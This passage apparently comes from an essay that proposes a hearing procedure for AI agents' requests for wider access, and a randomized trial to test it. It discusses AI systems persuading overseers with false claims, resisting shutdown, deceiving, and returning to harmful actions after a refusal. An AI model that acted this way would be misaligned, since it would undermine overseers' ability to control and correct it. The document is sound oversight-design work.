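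The AI's advantage apparently came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Accuracy seemed to matter little, because false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants were poor at noticing when their partner made things up.

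A committee reading a written request is in a better position to resist persuasion than these participants. Its members can check records, consult one another and hear the case for refusing, and a fixed document can't adapt to a reader's doubts. They will also judge particular facts more often than general policy. But expertise may protect them less than they expect. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants, compared with 7.0 among the less informed. A length limit doesn't make a system harmless either, since the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater.

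Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure how much of the effect fades in a week, so we can't tell from their results whether a short delay before the vote would help. The results are still a good reason for a committee to keep its voting members from talking directly with the system.

### Safeguards for a hearing

A fixed form would limit how much the system could argue. It might allow 300 words and five factual claims, with fields for what access the system wants, for which task, for how long, and where a reader can check each claim. The limit of five is arbitrary, but staff could check that many claims before a meeting. Panel members would send any questions in writing through the guardian.

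The guardian is also the person the system has the best chance of persuading. For a similar reason, Hastings-Woodhouse would keep staff who carry out stop orders away from the model. A guardian has to question the system to represent it, so the better protection is to give the guardian no vote and replace them regularly.

An opposing advocate should see the same records and argue for refusal. Nobody filled that role in the Carter Page surveillance case. The advocate should look especially for what a petition leaves out, since a petition can mislead even when every statement in it is true.

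The panel should decide only on facts that others have checked. An agent might write that its task needs a price list published yesterday and that its stored copy of the web is 40 days old. Staff can confirm both in minutes. The panel should give no weight to the agent's promise never to misuse wider access, because it can't reliably tell an honest system from a dishonest one. This disadvantages an honest system whose best argument concerns its own intentions.

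Making a request should never count against a system, or the system will have a reason to hide what it wants. Staff still have to act on what a request reveals. If a system mentions a gap in the network filter, staff should close the gap and may need to pause the run while they do. They should record that they paused it because of the gap, not because of the request.

Training could unintentionally undermine this rule. If developers reward models for successful petitions, the models will learn to say whatever persuades panels, true or not, and penalising petitions will teach them to keep quiet. The safest course is to keep petition outcomes out of the training data.

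### What a trial would have to measure

A trial would need to distinguish petitions from resistance. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) includes a scoring scheme that researchers could adapt. A judging model records whether an agent did nothing, made an internal appeal, acted through a specified channel, or used deception or some other means. It ignores views that appear only in the agent's private notes. Without these distinctions, researchers would count every petition as resistance and could conclude that a successful procedure had failed.

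Researchers should assign runs at random to three groups. In the first, agents would have no channel for petitions. In the second, a petition would delay shutdown until the panel decided. In the third, agents would know from the start that keepers would shut them down first and hear their case afterwards. If the second and third groups behaved equally well before shutdown, keepers could offer hearings without letting agents postpone it. The scenarios should include impossible tasks and cuts in access as well as replacement, and none should resemble the models' training examples.

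Harmful actions may be rare in newer models, so the trial would have to be large. If they occurred in 1% of runs and a channel halved that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Software can handle that many runs, which is too many for a human panel.

The panel would therefore need a smaller test of its own, using petitions for which the researchers already know the right answer. Some should be justified but badly argued, and others persuasive but false. The researchers would count wrongful grants and wrongful refusals separately, then repeat the test once without the opposing advocate and once without the length limit to see how much each helps.

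They should also keep watching the agents after a refusal, leaving them the same tools and opportunities to do harm. If harmful actions became rarer before the decision but correspondingly more common after it, the procedure would only have delayed them.
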